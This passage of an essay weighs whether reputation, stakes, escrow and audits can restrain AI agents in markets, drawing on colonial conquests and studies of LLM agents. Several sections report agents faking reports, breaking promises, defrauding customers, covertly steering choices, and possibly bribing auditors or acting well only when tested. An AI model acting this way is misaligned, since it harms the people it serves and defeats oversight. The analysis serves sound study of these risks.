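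Divisions among stronger powers might not protect weaker ones. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Kokotajlo recalled that Cortés had to break off his conquest to defeat a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him, and that Pizarro's men fought a civil war in Peru. European powers fought one another throughout the colonial period and still took over much of the world. In Banda, for example, rivalry between the English and Dutch companies protected some islanders only until the companies decided they would do better by cooperating.

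Disease helps explain the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Smallpox killed a large part of the population in both places, including the Inca emperor, whose death set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading more history. He points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. That example is weaker than it looks, though. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but that year Afonso failed to take Aden, which guarded the route to the Red Sea, and Asian merchants continued to send spices that way.

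These cases can show how protection fails but not how often, because nobody has listed every encounter between unequal traders and counted how many ended in conquest. The three great conquerors are not a representative sample. Kokotajlo replies that they came from one small region within a few decades, and that few comparable attempts failed. But some did fail badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. The same caution applies to Banda and Tasmania, which are well known because they were disasters.

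Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, thinks such stories are misleading. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes that AIs which own property would hesitate to rob people because doing so would undermine everyone's ownership. Assadi also argues that conquerors seldom took everything. Assadi regards Cherokee removal as irrational for the United States, and Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything benefited the conquerors. In Tasmania, the gap in capability was enormous and the two sides had never shared a system of property. Assadi expects AIs to join the human economy gradually, so neither condition would apply to them.

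Assadi gave more examples in an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, and several need correcting. He is right that some of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma's descendants became Spanish nobles, and that the Nizams of Hyderabad, in southern India, kept their throne until 1948. But the Nizams had lost whole provinces and much of their independence to the British long before then. He also says the adviser Yelü Chucai talked the Mongols out of killing the people of northern China to make room for pasture. That story comes from accounts of Yelü's life, not from *The Secret History of the Mongols* as Assadi says, and Yelü was a Khitan, not a Mongol noble.

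Yelü argued that living farmers would pay taxes. If the story is true, it is good evidence that conquerors may spare people who are worth more alive. It gives no reason to expect the same for people who are no longer worth anything to the conqueror.

The account of Tasmania is the least reliable. In the interview, Assadi calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct", though he mentions one small population descended from seal hunters and Aboriginal women. The written version says only that they died out. Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community, descended from families on the Bass Strait islands and from others on the main island, and about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. The place of exile was Flinders Island, not "Baffin Island". Assadi also mentions a claim that the Tasmanians had lost the ability to make fire, but adds that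 it is disputed. *The Polemics of Making Fire in Tasmania* (Taylor, 2008) shows how thin the evidence for this claim is.

Assadi also says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but Robinson negotiated with the last fighting groups at the end of 1831. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they came in because of promises Robinson made them, which the government then broke. Governor Arthur later called it "a fatal error" that the British had made no treaty when they first settled the island. The colonists could have bargained much earlier but didn't, because they could get the land without bargaining.

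The Cherokee are a better test of Assadi's argument than the Tasmanians, because they had gone a long way towards joining the stronger side's system of property. They had treaties, farms, a constitution and a favourable Supreme Court ruling. But Georgia barred them from testifying against white people in its courts, and the president would not enforce the ruling. Sharing a system of property protected them only as far as those in power were willing to apply it to them.

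Assadi argues that the removal taught tribes further west not to trust the United States and so made later wars worse. Some evidence supports this. The five nations removed from the Southeast, including the Cherokee, all signed treaties with the Confederacy in the Civil War, according to CUNY's *Native Dispossession, Resistance, and Survival Beyond the Civil War*. The government's attempt to remove the Seminole from Florida led to a war that lasted from 1835 to 1842 and killed about 1,500 American servicemen. But a bad reputation does little harm to a power when the people who know about it still have to deal with that power. The Sioux and other western tribes signed major treaties with the United States at Fort Laramie in 1851 and 1868, presumably because they had few better choices.

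Removal also profited the people who pushed for it. Claudio Saunt, in *Unworthy Republic* (2020), describes how southern planters and northern investors made money from the emptied land. Removal harmed soldiers, taxpayers and, above all, the people expelled. Even if the United States as a whole lost by it, that did not stop those who stood to gain.

Assadi's contrast between Jackson and Jefferson is also too sharp. According to LibreTexts' *The Indian Wars and Federal Peace Policies*, Jefferson himself hoped that Indians might live apart in the West, and removal had long been part of federal policy. In the interview, Assadi calls Jefferson's plan a "semi-coerced sale" that would have left the Indians with perhaps a tenth of their land, and thinks it made economic sense for the United States. If so, the rational policy for the stronger side was to take about nine-tenths of the weaker side's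 land. Assadi suggests that the Cherokee might have ended up better off, because modern farming needs less land. That would depend on whether they could keep the remaining tenth, and on who decided how much they needed.

"Total expropriation" is therefore a poor standard for judging whether people would be safe. The weavers of Bengal kept their looms, and most conquered peoples kept some of their land. In Mexico the Spanish ruled through local nobles and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. A member of the Moctezuma family with a Spanish title had fared fairly well, but the farmers who paid him tribute had not chosen the arrangement and could not leave it.

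## Can an AI agent have a reputation to lose?

Refusing to trade with a cheat, alone or with others, punishes it only if people can connect it to its bad record. Everyone who dealt with the United States after the removal of the Cherokee knew which country it was, but a shopkeeper who buys a fake report from an AI agent may not know whether the next agent to offer her a report is the same seller under another name.

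### What a record attaches to

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus the software that lets it act. The model's behavior comes from its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. An operator can run thousands of copies of the same weights at once. Each copy works from instructions, usually a principal's, and trades through some kind of account. Buyers could keep a record of the weights, the operator, the copy, the instructions, the principal or the account.

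| Record of | How a cheat could escape it | How a good record could mislead buyers |
|---|---|---|
| The account | Open another | The owner may sell it, or put a different model behind it |
| The running copy | Shut it down and start a fresh one | Its instructions may change tomorrow |
| The weights | Retrain them a little and rename the model | Another operator may give the same weights dishonest instructions |
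| The developer | Set up a new company | Its next model may behave differently |
| The principal | Trade through a front company or another agent | It may switch to a cheaper and less honest agent |

Losing a good record deters an agent only if it cares about the business that goes with the record. The shopkeeper's agent valued next month's dollar at 95 cents, and a one in ten chance each month that the dealings would end was just enough to make it cheat. Suppose that chance came entirely from its operator replacing it with a newer copy. An agent that cared only about its own sales would still cheat. One that cared about the account's earnings wouldn't mind being replaced, so its discount factor would return to 0.95 and it would stay honest. Which of these an AI cares about depends on its training and instructions, and buyers can rarely check either.

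Tracking the conduct of all copies that share the same weights could deter cheating more than tracking each copy separately. If every copy's customers leave when any one copy cheats, the effect is like a joint boycott. But this works only if each copy cares about the others' sales. A shared record would also let one dishonest operator ruin a model's reputation for everyone else who uses it, and a seller can lie about which model it runs.

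A record is hardest to shed when it is kept on the agent's principal and the law can find that principal. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose tying every agent to a responsible human through a chain of ownership, so that penalties reach someone with money and a legal identity. They expect agents to behave well as a group if most owners are reasonable. But the chain may be long, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that an agent may act for another agent whose objectives nobody knows. Punishing an owner also does little to restrain an AI that the owner can't control, unless the AI wants to spare the owner.

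### New names and false reviewers

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied identity reset in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when the worry was people changing their names online. They found strangers can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting worse treatment until they have built up a record. They also proved that no other arrangement could do much better. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have come back under new names.

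The shopkeeper's trade shows how large the dues might be. If new names are free and buyers treat them like old ones, the agent can sell a fake every month and keep nearly all of the 70 dollars, instead of earning 10 dollars honestly. A more patient agent would be no more honest, because it would still lose nothing by cheating.

Suppose every new name costs 67 dollars and the agent's discount factor is 0.9. Having to buy a name next month costs the agent 60.30 dollars in today's money, slightly more than the 60 dollars it gains from selling a fake, so it stays honest. An honest newcomer would still pay the fee, since a lifetime of honest sales is worth 100 dollars to it, but the fee takes about two-thirds of that. If the discount factor is below 0.857, no fee works, because any fee high enough to deter cheating is more than an honest newcomer can expect to earn.

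Buyers could instead ignore any name less than a year old. That is a much weaker defence against software than against people, because an agent could register a hundred names today and let them all age. Friedman and Resnick also suggested free names, limited to one per person. Whoever issued such names to AI agents would have to decide whether two copies of the same model count as one agent or two.

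When new names are easy to get, it is also easy to fake a good reputation using false identities, which computer scientists call Sybils. ERC-8004, the proposed standard for agent registries, stops an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the owner can open another account and use that to review it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and review on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

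| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service to offer | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as part of a coordinated group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without reviews if those reviewers are ignored | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

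The flagged reviewers' accounts first received money from a shared source, which suggests but doesn't prove that they worked together. The low cost of a review is a clearer problem. One top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a score of 90, and a hostile review is just as cheap, so a rival could ruin an honest agent's record for a few cents. Over 98 per cent of reviews came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a particular task. These were the registries' first few months, and most of the registered agents were unused placeholders. But *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the number of registered agents had passed 550,000 by October.

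Zhang and colleagues limit how much money a cheat can take, however many false reviewers it invents, and don't try to identify those reviewers. In their design, each participant sets a limit on how far it trusts certain others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller with enough unused credit. Suppose two honest agents each trust a cheat up to 10 dollars, and no other honest agent trusts it at all. The cheat can create 10,000 identities that all vouch for one another, but honest buyers can never have more than 20 dollars at risk with the whole group. Credit used by a payment is restored after a satisfactory deal and permanently removed after a complaint.

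A malicious buyer could make false complaints to use up the trust between honest agents. The design restricts this by making the buyer first spend money with honest sellers, and each dollar spent can destroy only a few dollars' worth of trust. In prototype tests, approving an ordinary payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. Someone still has to use judgment to set the limits, and the network starts from participants whom everyone assumes to be honest. A cheat could also earn higher limits by selling honestly for a while, then take everything those limits allow.

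### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

Gatta and colleagues built their model around this last danger. An agent has a score, which measures how well buyers rate it, and a record, whose length measures how much evidence supports the score. Both bring in business. The agent can earn fees on that business by being honest, or it can steal part of it, lose its reputation and start again.

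In a single period, cheating is certain to bring the agent more than honesty if

[θ − f − k(1 − a)]v − R > 0.

The symbols stand for the following:

- v is the value of the business that buyers entrust to the agent in the period.
- θ is the share of that business it can steal.
- f is the share it earns in fees if it is honest.
- k is its stake, as a share of the business, which it forfeits if it cheats.
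- a is what it costs an honest agent to tie up each dollar of stake for the period, for example in lost interest.
- R is the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating, including the cost of a new name.

An agent that cheats gets θv but loses R and its stake of kv. An honest agent gets fv, minus akv for tying up the stake. Subtracting the honest agent's payoff from the cheat's gives the condition.

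Suppose θ = 0.6, f = 0.1, k = 0.2, a = 0.05 and R = 0.2. The expression in square brackets is then 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.19 = 0.31.

| | v = 0.8 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cheating | 0.120 | 0 |
| Payoff from honesty | 0.072 | 0.045 |
| Advantage of cheating | 0.048 | −0.045 |

Cheating is profitable only for the busier agent, and the threshold is about v = 0.65. These figures leave out the cost of doing good work, which only an honest agent bears. If that cost were more than 0.045, cheating would also be profitable at v = 0.5.

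In Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples, the business an agent attracts, v, is the square root of the product of its score and the length of its record, both measured from 0 to 1. An agent with a score of 0.8 and a record of length 0.8 attracts business of 0.8, while one with the same score and a record of 0.31 attracts about 0.5. The agent with the longer record therefore has more to gain by cheating this month, even though a buyer would naturally prefer it.

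That comparison covers only one period, but the main reason to keep a good reputation is the business it brings later. With a discount factor of 0.9 and v = 0.8, staying honest for good is worth 0.72 to the agent. Cheating would earn it only about 0.12 in total if it then lost almost all its business. But if it could win back all its business at once under a new name, it would do best to cheat in every period, however patient it was, because it would make 0.12 each time instead of 0.072.

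An agent's honesty therefore depends largely on how fast it can rebuild its reputation. The result in this example also depends heavily on the cost R being 0.2, and a new name for software may cost almost nothing. If R is zero, cheating brings in 0.32, and honesty is more profitable only if a cheat then gets no business for at least five periods.

Gatta and colleagues solve the full problem, in which an agent rebuilds its reputation gradually. A better reputation always makes the agent better off, but it doesn't always make it more honest. When reputations change very slowly, more business increases the temptation to cheat if

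(θ − k)(1 − d) > f − ak,

where d is the discount factor. The right side is what an honest agent earns on each unit of business, and the left side is what a cheat nets from it, spread over all the periods to come. With the numbers above, growth makes the agent more tempted to cheat if its discount factor is below 0.775 and less tempted if it is higher.

In one of their numerical examples, an agent can steal 70 per cent of its business, earns 6 per cent in fees, pays 0.05 to start again and has a discount factor of 0.9. Under their formula for slowly changing reputations, an agent with no stake cheats once the size of its business, v, passes about 0.45. A stake of a tenth of its business keeps it honest at any size. Without the prospect of future business, the stake would have to be about 61 per cent. A modest stake can therefore deter cheating when the agent also risks losing future business,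 though this assumes that a cheat's new record takes a very long time to grow. The formula becomes less accurate as reputations change faster.

Having to start again under a new name can also punish a cheat more than keeping its old name with a lower score. Cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the cheat had to start again, because a cheat that kept its old name also kept its long record. A rating system that averages one fraud into a thousand good reviews therefore gives little protection. An agent that can choose between its old name and a new one will pick whichever leaves it with more business.

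Stakes tie up honest agents' money, and Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake leads these agents to put less effort into their work because it makes extra business less profitable. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make some agents more tempted to cheat, though under the model's assumptions it never turns an honest agent dishonest. One of those assumptions is that cheating damages the cheat's reputation, which it won't if buyers never notice.

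### What registries, escrow and stakes add

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries to record agents' identities, buyers' reviews and independent checks of agents' work. A checker might, for example, run a job again and forfeit money if it reported the result wrongly. The draft left scoring, payment and the rules for forfeiting money to other systems. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed use of the third registry on the main networks by mid-May 2026, so buyers had only identities and reviews to rely on.

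The registry ties reviews to a token that represents the agent, and the token's owner can sell it, so a cheat could buy a good reputation instead of earning one. A Maghribi trader might trade on his family's name, but he couldn't sell it to a stranger. Critics in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004* objected that an agent might perform differently after a sale, and that the standard registers the addresses of services, not agents.

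A bad record on one blockchain doesn't automatically follow an agent to another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking the records, would make penalties stay with an agent even if it later cut the link to the blockchain where it had misbehaved. The agent could still start a new identity.

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the work is done. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a draft escrow standard from February 2026 in which the buyer deposits the money at the start and an evaluator decides whether it goes to the seller or back to the buyer. For the shopkeeper this works much like paying after delivery, but it also protects the agent from a buyer who takes a good report and refuses to pay. The evaluator may miss some fakes, though, just as she might. It could also take bribes, like the judge at the medieval fairs, or be the seller itself under another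 name. Escrow covers only the payment, so it doesn't protect the shopkeeper's bank account from an agent that has access to it.

A stake can deter even an agent that plans to disappear. If the agent puts up 60 dollars and forfeits it whenever it sells a fake, it gains nothing by cheating, even if it then changes its name. If only half of all fakes are discovered, the stake has to be 120 dollars. An agent with twenty customers has to put up a separate stake for each, because a single stake of 120 dollars wouldn't deter it from cheating all of them in the same month.

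Stakes become impractical when an agent could steal much more than it could earn. The stake would have to be 5,000 dollars to deter an agent that can empty the shopkeeper's 5,000-dollar account and vanish. If tying up money costs 1 per cent a month, this stake would cost the agent 50 dollars a month, five times its profit from an honest report. An honest agent would refuse the job on those terms, so the shopkeeper would do better to keep the account out of the agent's reach.

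None of these arrangements establishes who controls an agent, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agents' identity among the things still missing. All of them also work only if the agent cannot tamper with the registry, corrupt the evaluator or take back its stake. Although that is reasonable to assume of a small-time cheat, it is risky to assume of an AI far more capable than the people who built the system.

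### Do present agents respond to reputation?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba in four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but a selfish player does better still by not cooperating. In the simplest, the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point to give the other player 2. The researchers told each model to get as many points as it could for itself, and had different models play each other.

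They then changed the conditions. In some versions, the same players met repeatedly. In others, players met new partners each round and could see what each partner had done in the last three rounds, and sometimes also how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. There was always an 80 per cent chance of another round. In further versions, the models could hand their decision to a mediator or agree on binding contracts that made one player pay another for certain choices.

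| Conditions | Share of the possible gains from cooperation |
|---|---|
| One round, no record | 7% |
| Same partners each round | 59% |
| New partners, with their recent record | 32% |
| New partners, with their record and that of their earlier partners | 23% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Binding contract | 80% |

Impatience doesn't explain the poor results for reputation. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who betrays a cooperative partner gains 1 point immediately, but loses 1 point in every later round if everyone then stops cooperating with it. Cooperating therefore scores at least as well as betraying when the chance of another round is 50 per cent or more, so 80 per cent should have been more than enough. Reputation even worked slightly better when the chance of another round was lower, which is the opposite of what we would expect in theory.

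The models did punish bad behavior, refusing to cooperate 80 to 100 per cent of the time with a partner that had refused in the previous round. But they didn't reward good behavior, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. If buyers behaved like this, a new name would be worth more than a good reputation, the reverse of Friedman and Resnick's dues. The games don't quite establish this, because partners lacked a record only in the first round, and cooperation may simply have declined as the games went on.

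Reputation also requires harder judgments than repeated dealing does. A player who sees that a partner refused to cooperate has to work out whether the partner was cheating or punishing a cheat. The longer records gave the models the information to tell the difference, but the models cooperated less when they had it. This suggests they might do badly in a system like Greif's coalition, in which traders have to shun a cheat without shunning one another. The result may be out of date, because all six models date from 2024 or 2025 and much stronger ones have since appeared.

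Repeated dealing looks more promising. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models scored best, players who dealt with each other repeatedly ended up with 99 per cent of the possible gains. The researchers couldn't run the same simulation for reputation.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested what agents do when breaking a promise can't hurt them later in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). Two copies of the same model move across a small board towards a goal, and each move uses up a chip of the right color. Each player's chips are mostly one color, so it may need the other's help. A player can promise to spend a chip on one of its partner's later moves and then refuse.

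Across six models, players failed to make 32 per cent of the payments they had promised. The rate was 1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B, though some players failed to pay because they had run out of chips. Each pair played a board only once, so the study doesn't test reputation, but it does show that some models mostly keep their promises with no future trade at stake. A buyer would need to know which model she was dealing with. Knowing the developer wouldn't be enough, because Meta's LLaMA Maverick failed to make 13 per cent of its promised payments and its LLaMA Scout 53 per cent.

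The researchers then let the players agree on contracts that a program enforced. If a player couldn't make a payment it had agreed to, it scored zero, which works like forfeiting a stake. The two players' joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help, the weaker player's average score rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

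But enforcement didn't guarantee good terms. When the players bargained over points instead of moves, only one of them got anything from the other on 39 per cent of these unequal boards. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. On boards where each player needed the other, contracts worked better in code than in ordinary language. Both players reached the goal 79 per cent of the time with a contract in code and 61 per cent with no contract. With a contract in ordinary language, which another model had to interpret, the figure was 46 per cent, partly because players relied on the contract and stopped making the other trades they needed.

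## Can people tell when a better-informed AI agent has cheated them?

A record of past conduct, or a contract that a program enforces, helps the shopkeeper only against misconduct that somebody discovers. If the agent makes up a January report that a foreign supplier is reliable, she may find out in April, when the supplier fails to deliver. She may never find out if the report answers a question she can't check, such as whether a product will harm her customers' health in twenty years. She may also never learn that she paid 89 dollars for a sound report when the agent would have accepted 65.

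Reputation can punish cheating that is discovered late, though less severely than cheating discovered promptly. An agent that fakes every report until she finds out makes 70 dollars a month instead of 10. If she takes n months to find out, faking is worth 70(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d), compared with 10/(1 − d) for staying honest forever. Honesty therefore pays only if dⁿ is at least 6/7.

| When she discovers the first fake | Discount factor needed for honesty |
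|---|---|
| Before her next order | 0.857 |
| After three months | 0.950 |
| After a year | 0.987 |
| Never | None is high enough |

The high price doesn't count against the agent at all, so it can overcharge her for years and keep a spotless record.

### Bad faith or bad luck?

She may not learn much even from a bad result that she can see. Most foreign suppliers are sound, so a made-up report will often turn out to be right. Suppose 20 per cent of her orders go wrong when the report is honest and 35 per cent when it is made up. If she first puts the chance that the agent is faking reports at 10 per cent, one bad order should raise it only to about 16 per cent, so if she dismissed the agent then, she would probably be dismissing an honest one.

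She could wait for more evidence and drop the agent only after a year in which at least five of her twelve orders go wrong. Each year she would have a 42 per cent chance of dropping an agent that always faked and a 7 per cent chance of dropping an honest one. The honest agent would keep her business for about 14 years on average and earn 1,650 dollars, while the faking agent would keep it for only 2.4 years but earn about 2,020 dollars. Faking would therefore pay better however patient the agent was. If she waited for six bad orders in a year, she would drop fewer honest agents. Honesty could then pay better than constant faking, but only if the agent was very patient, with a discount factor of about 0.999 a month.

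### Work the buyer can never judge

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Some repairs and medical treatments are like this. For example, a patient who recovers may not know whether she needed the operation.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market of this kind, in which copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both experts and customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert could tell which. A solution was worth 10 dollars. A big treatment cost the expert 6 dollars and solved either problem, while a small treatment cost 2 dollars and solved only the small one. In single-round markets, experts with no particular objective charged on average about 8 dollars for the big treatment and 5 dollars for the small one. At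 those prices, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Problem | What the expert does | Expert's profit | Customer's gain | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Treats it honestly | 3 | 5 | Solved, for 5 dollars |
| Small | Gives the small treatment, bills for the big one | 6 | 2 | Solved, for 8 dollars |
| Small | Gives the big treatment | 2 | 2 | Solved, for 8 dollars |
| Big | Treats it honestly | 2 | 2 | Solved, for 8 dollars |
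| Big | Gives the small treatment, bills for the big one | 6 | −8 | Not solved, for 8 dollars |

A customer whose problem is solved for 8 dollars can't tell honest treatment from either kind of fraud. But she can see when an expert leaves a big problem unsolved.

In markets that lasted 16 rounds, the AI customers made little use of even this information. Prices fell and nearly all the customers took part, although the experts almost always intended to cheat unless the researchers told them to care about fairness or everyone's total payoff. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds raised the four customers' total earnings from 103 to 184 dollars when the experts had no particular objective. But when the experts were told to maximise their own payoff, it lowered the customers' earnings from 160 to 55 dollars, less than the 102 they could have earned by staying out of the market.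 These customers kept going back to experts that lost them money because the prices looked low. All the players knew which round was the last, which weakens reputation in theory, and different models might have done better. Still, sellers have little reason to be honest with a buyer that considers only price.

Repeated dealing can encourage poor work. *Doing Less for More* (2025), a model of expert services, links undertreatment to repeated dealing and the cost of searching for another expert. A customer whose problem is half solved may have to come back and pay again, which can give the expert a reason to do the job badly. In the same model, a larger share of honest experts can leave customers worse off, because customers become more willing to accept any expert's recommendation, and this gives dishonest experts more reason to defraud them.

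### Can a trade that people choose still harm them?

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) presents an updated version of a book about voluntary cooperation that Duettmann wrote with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson. The original version of its AI chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, proposes bringing AIs into a system of voluntary dealings instead of trying to build one all-powerful AI with the right values. People and AIs would trade only when both expected to gain by their own standards.

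One reader of the online version objected that trades with a superintelligent AI need not benefit people, because people make systematic mistakes about what is good for them. The reader added that anyone who could tell which trades were really good for people would already have solved much of the problem of giving an AI the right values, a problem that voluntary trade was supposed to avoid.

The shopkeeper's mistakes do her more harm if they are systematic. Suppose a service is worth 90 dollars to her, but she guesses 80, 90 or 100, with equal chances. An AI that could work out each guess would charge her a dollar less than it. She would accept every offer and gain a dollar on average, because her mistakes cancel out. If she tends to overrate such services, and guesses 90, 100 or 110 instead, she still accepts every offer but loses 9 dollars on average. She would correct her guesses if she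 could see afterwards what the service had been worth. The harm can therefore last only where she can't judge the result, or where the AI can keep finding new things for her to overrate.

People usually seem to be better off for buying from mechanics and doctors who know far more than they do, partly because these experts don't take every advantage they could. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, cites evidence of widespread inefficiency and exploitation in repairs, medicine and taxi rides, but also notes that such markets often work better than theory predicts because many experts are more honest than self-interest would make them. In Erlei's own experiments, markets generally worked less well when people bought from AI experts than when they bought from other people, and the AI experts earned more at the customers' expense. Customers can also ask a second mechanic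 to check the first one's work, but if an AI knew far more than any person, only another AI could give a useful second opinion.

AI systems can already steer what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people chose their book | Picked a sponsored book | Average accuracy in spotting promoted books |
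|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that tried to persuade them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI that persuaded them while hiding its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels and warning had no statistically significant effect on how many people the AI persuaded. Whether the steering did any harm is less clear. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably no worse than the others, and people were about as willing to give up their book for a dollar whether or not an AI had persuaded them to choose it. When the researchers revealed the steering, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. A company that used the same methods to sell its worst or most expensive products could do real harm to its customers, few of whom would notice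 the steering.

In reply to another reader, Duettmann defended voluntary cooperation even where it doesn't leave everyone better off. This is reasonable, since the alternative is for somebody else to decide what people may buy. But consent protects people mainly from seizure and much less from bad terms.

### When one side has the better agent

People may not notice bad terms even when they can compare them with better ones. In Anthropic's office marketplace, where stronger agents got better prices, participants compared their results from all four markets side by side before learning which one was real, whereas an ordinary customer would see only her own deals. Twenty-eight people had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other. Of these, 17 preferred the stronger model's purchases and sales, and 11 preferred the weaker model's. A split at least that uneven would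 happen by chance about a third of the time, so we can't conclude from the study that people noticed any difference.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over cars, electronics and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. Compared with deals between two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid up to 2 per cent more for the same goods, and weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. Some buyers told the seller their budget and then paid more than the listed retail price. A person could have caught this mistake by checking the listed price, but the agents weren't acting for real people, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have.

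Picking the most capable model does not guarantee a good deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, while the strongest never did. But when the companies' best models negotiated with each other, the division of the gains depended more on which company had made each model and whether it was buying or selling. Google's best model got 67 per cent of the gains as a buyer, while Alibaba's got 27 per cent as a seller.

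Most of the variation in how the agents divided the gains came from how patient the researchers had told them to be. But in Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

Strong models also don't always bargain hard. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) measured how much of the range between a supplier's cost and its highest price each of 18 models kept for itself. A model that accepted the first quote would keep 50 per cent. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, kept 81 per cent, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, kept 60 per cent.

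An agent may also know more than its opponent without being more capable. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, only one copy knew both the lowest price the seller could accept and the highest the buyer could pay. The better-informed agents usually misled the other side but didn't profit from it. The less-informed side got between 58 and 70 per cent of the gains, apparently because it opened with extreme offers and the better-informed side made concessions.

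When the researchers trained a small model to make as much money as possible, without rewarding it for lying, it bargained better and became less honest. In one version, the average price was more than the goods were worth to the buyer. Present agents' failure to profit from secret information is therefore weak evidence that later agents will fail too.

### Who checks the checker?

Pooling complaints makes it easier to tell cheating from bad luck. If a hundred shopkeepers each buy one report a month and share their results, they can expect 20 bad orders a month from an honest agent and 35 from one that fakes every report. If they investigated whenever there were 28 or more, they would catch the faker in about 94 per cent of months and wrongly suspect an honest agent in about 3 per cent. But an agent that faked one report in ten would reach 28 in only 7 per cent of months, so it could hide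 its fakes among honest failures.

Sharing prices helps people spot bad terms as well. Anthropic could measure the stronger model's advantage because it had records of 782 deals, while no single participant had seen enough deals to notice it. Pooling doesn't help against poor work that nobody can recognise. Somebody also has to keep out false complaints, as with false ratings, and whoever runs the pool could take bribes to discard complaints, like the record-keeping judge at the fairs. Members could guard against this by keeping copies of what they submit and comparing them with what the pool publishes.

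People can sometimes buy work whose results they can check. Reid and colleagues point out that a program can often test software, while legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. The shopkeeper could also ask about some suppliers she knows well, so that she doesn't have to trust anyone else to check the agent's work. If a made-up verdict has an even chance of being right about each supplier, asking about two of them would expose a fake three times in four, and a discount factor of 0.889 would be enough to keep the agent honest. But this works only if the agent can't guess which suppliers she knows, because an AI that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test.

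Being able to check part of the work doesn't help buyers who ignore whether the prices give the seller a reason to lie. In another version of their market, Erlei and Meub let customers see which treatment they received, so experts couldn't bill for a treatment they hadn't given. An expert who charged 3 dollars for the small treatment and 7 for the big one would make a dollar on either and have no reason to lie. The AI customers judged experts by how low their prices were, not by whether the two profits were equal, and most of the fraud continued.

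Independent audits can cover work the buyer can't judge herself. If auditing a report costs as much as producing an honest one, checking every report would cost 60 dollars a month, twice the 30 dollars that the buyer and the agent together gain from an honest sale. Checking one in ten at random costs only 6 dollars a month on average, but the agent must then put up a stake of 600 dollars, so that a one in ten chance of losing it offsets the 60 dollars it gains from a fake. If tying up money costs 1 per cent a month, the stake and the audits together use up 12 of the 30 dollars.

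An agent facing the loss of 600 dollars would pay the auditor almost that much to keep quiet, so a larger stake makes a larger bribe worth paying. A second auditor could recheck some of the first one's work, but might take the same bribe. Somebody eventually has to compare a report with the facts, and there may be nobody who can do that for a far stronger AI. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, another AI model could rate the agents' honesty, but the researchers had told it both sides' true limits. A real auditor would have to find these out, possibly from the agent it was auditing.

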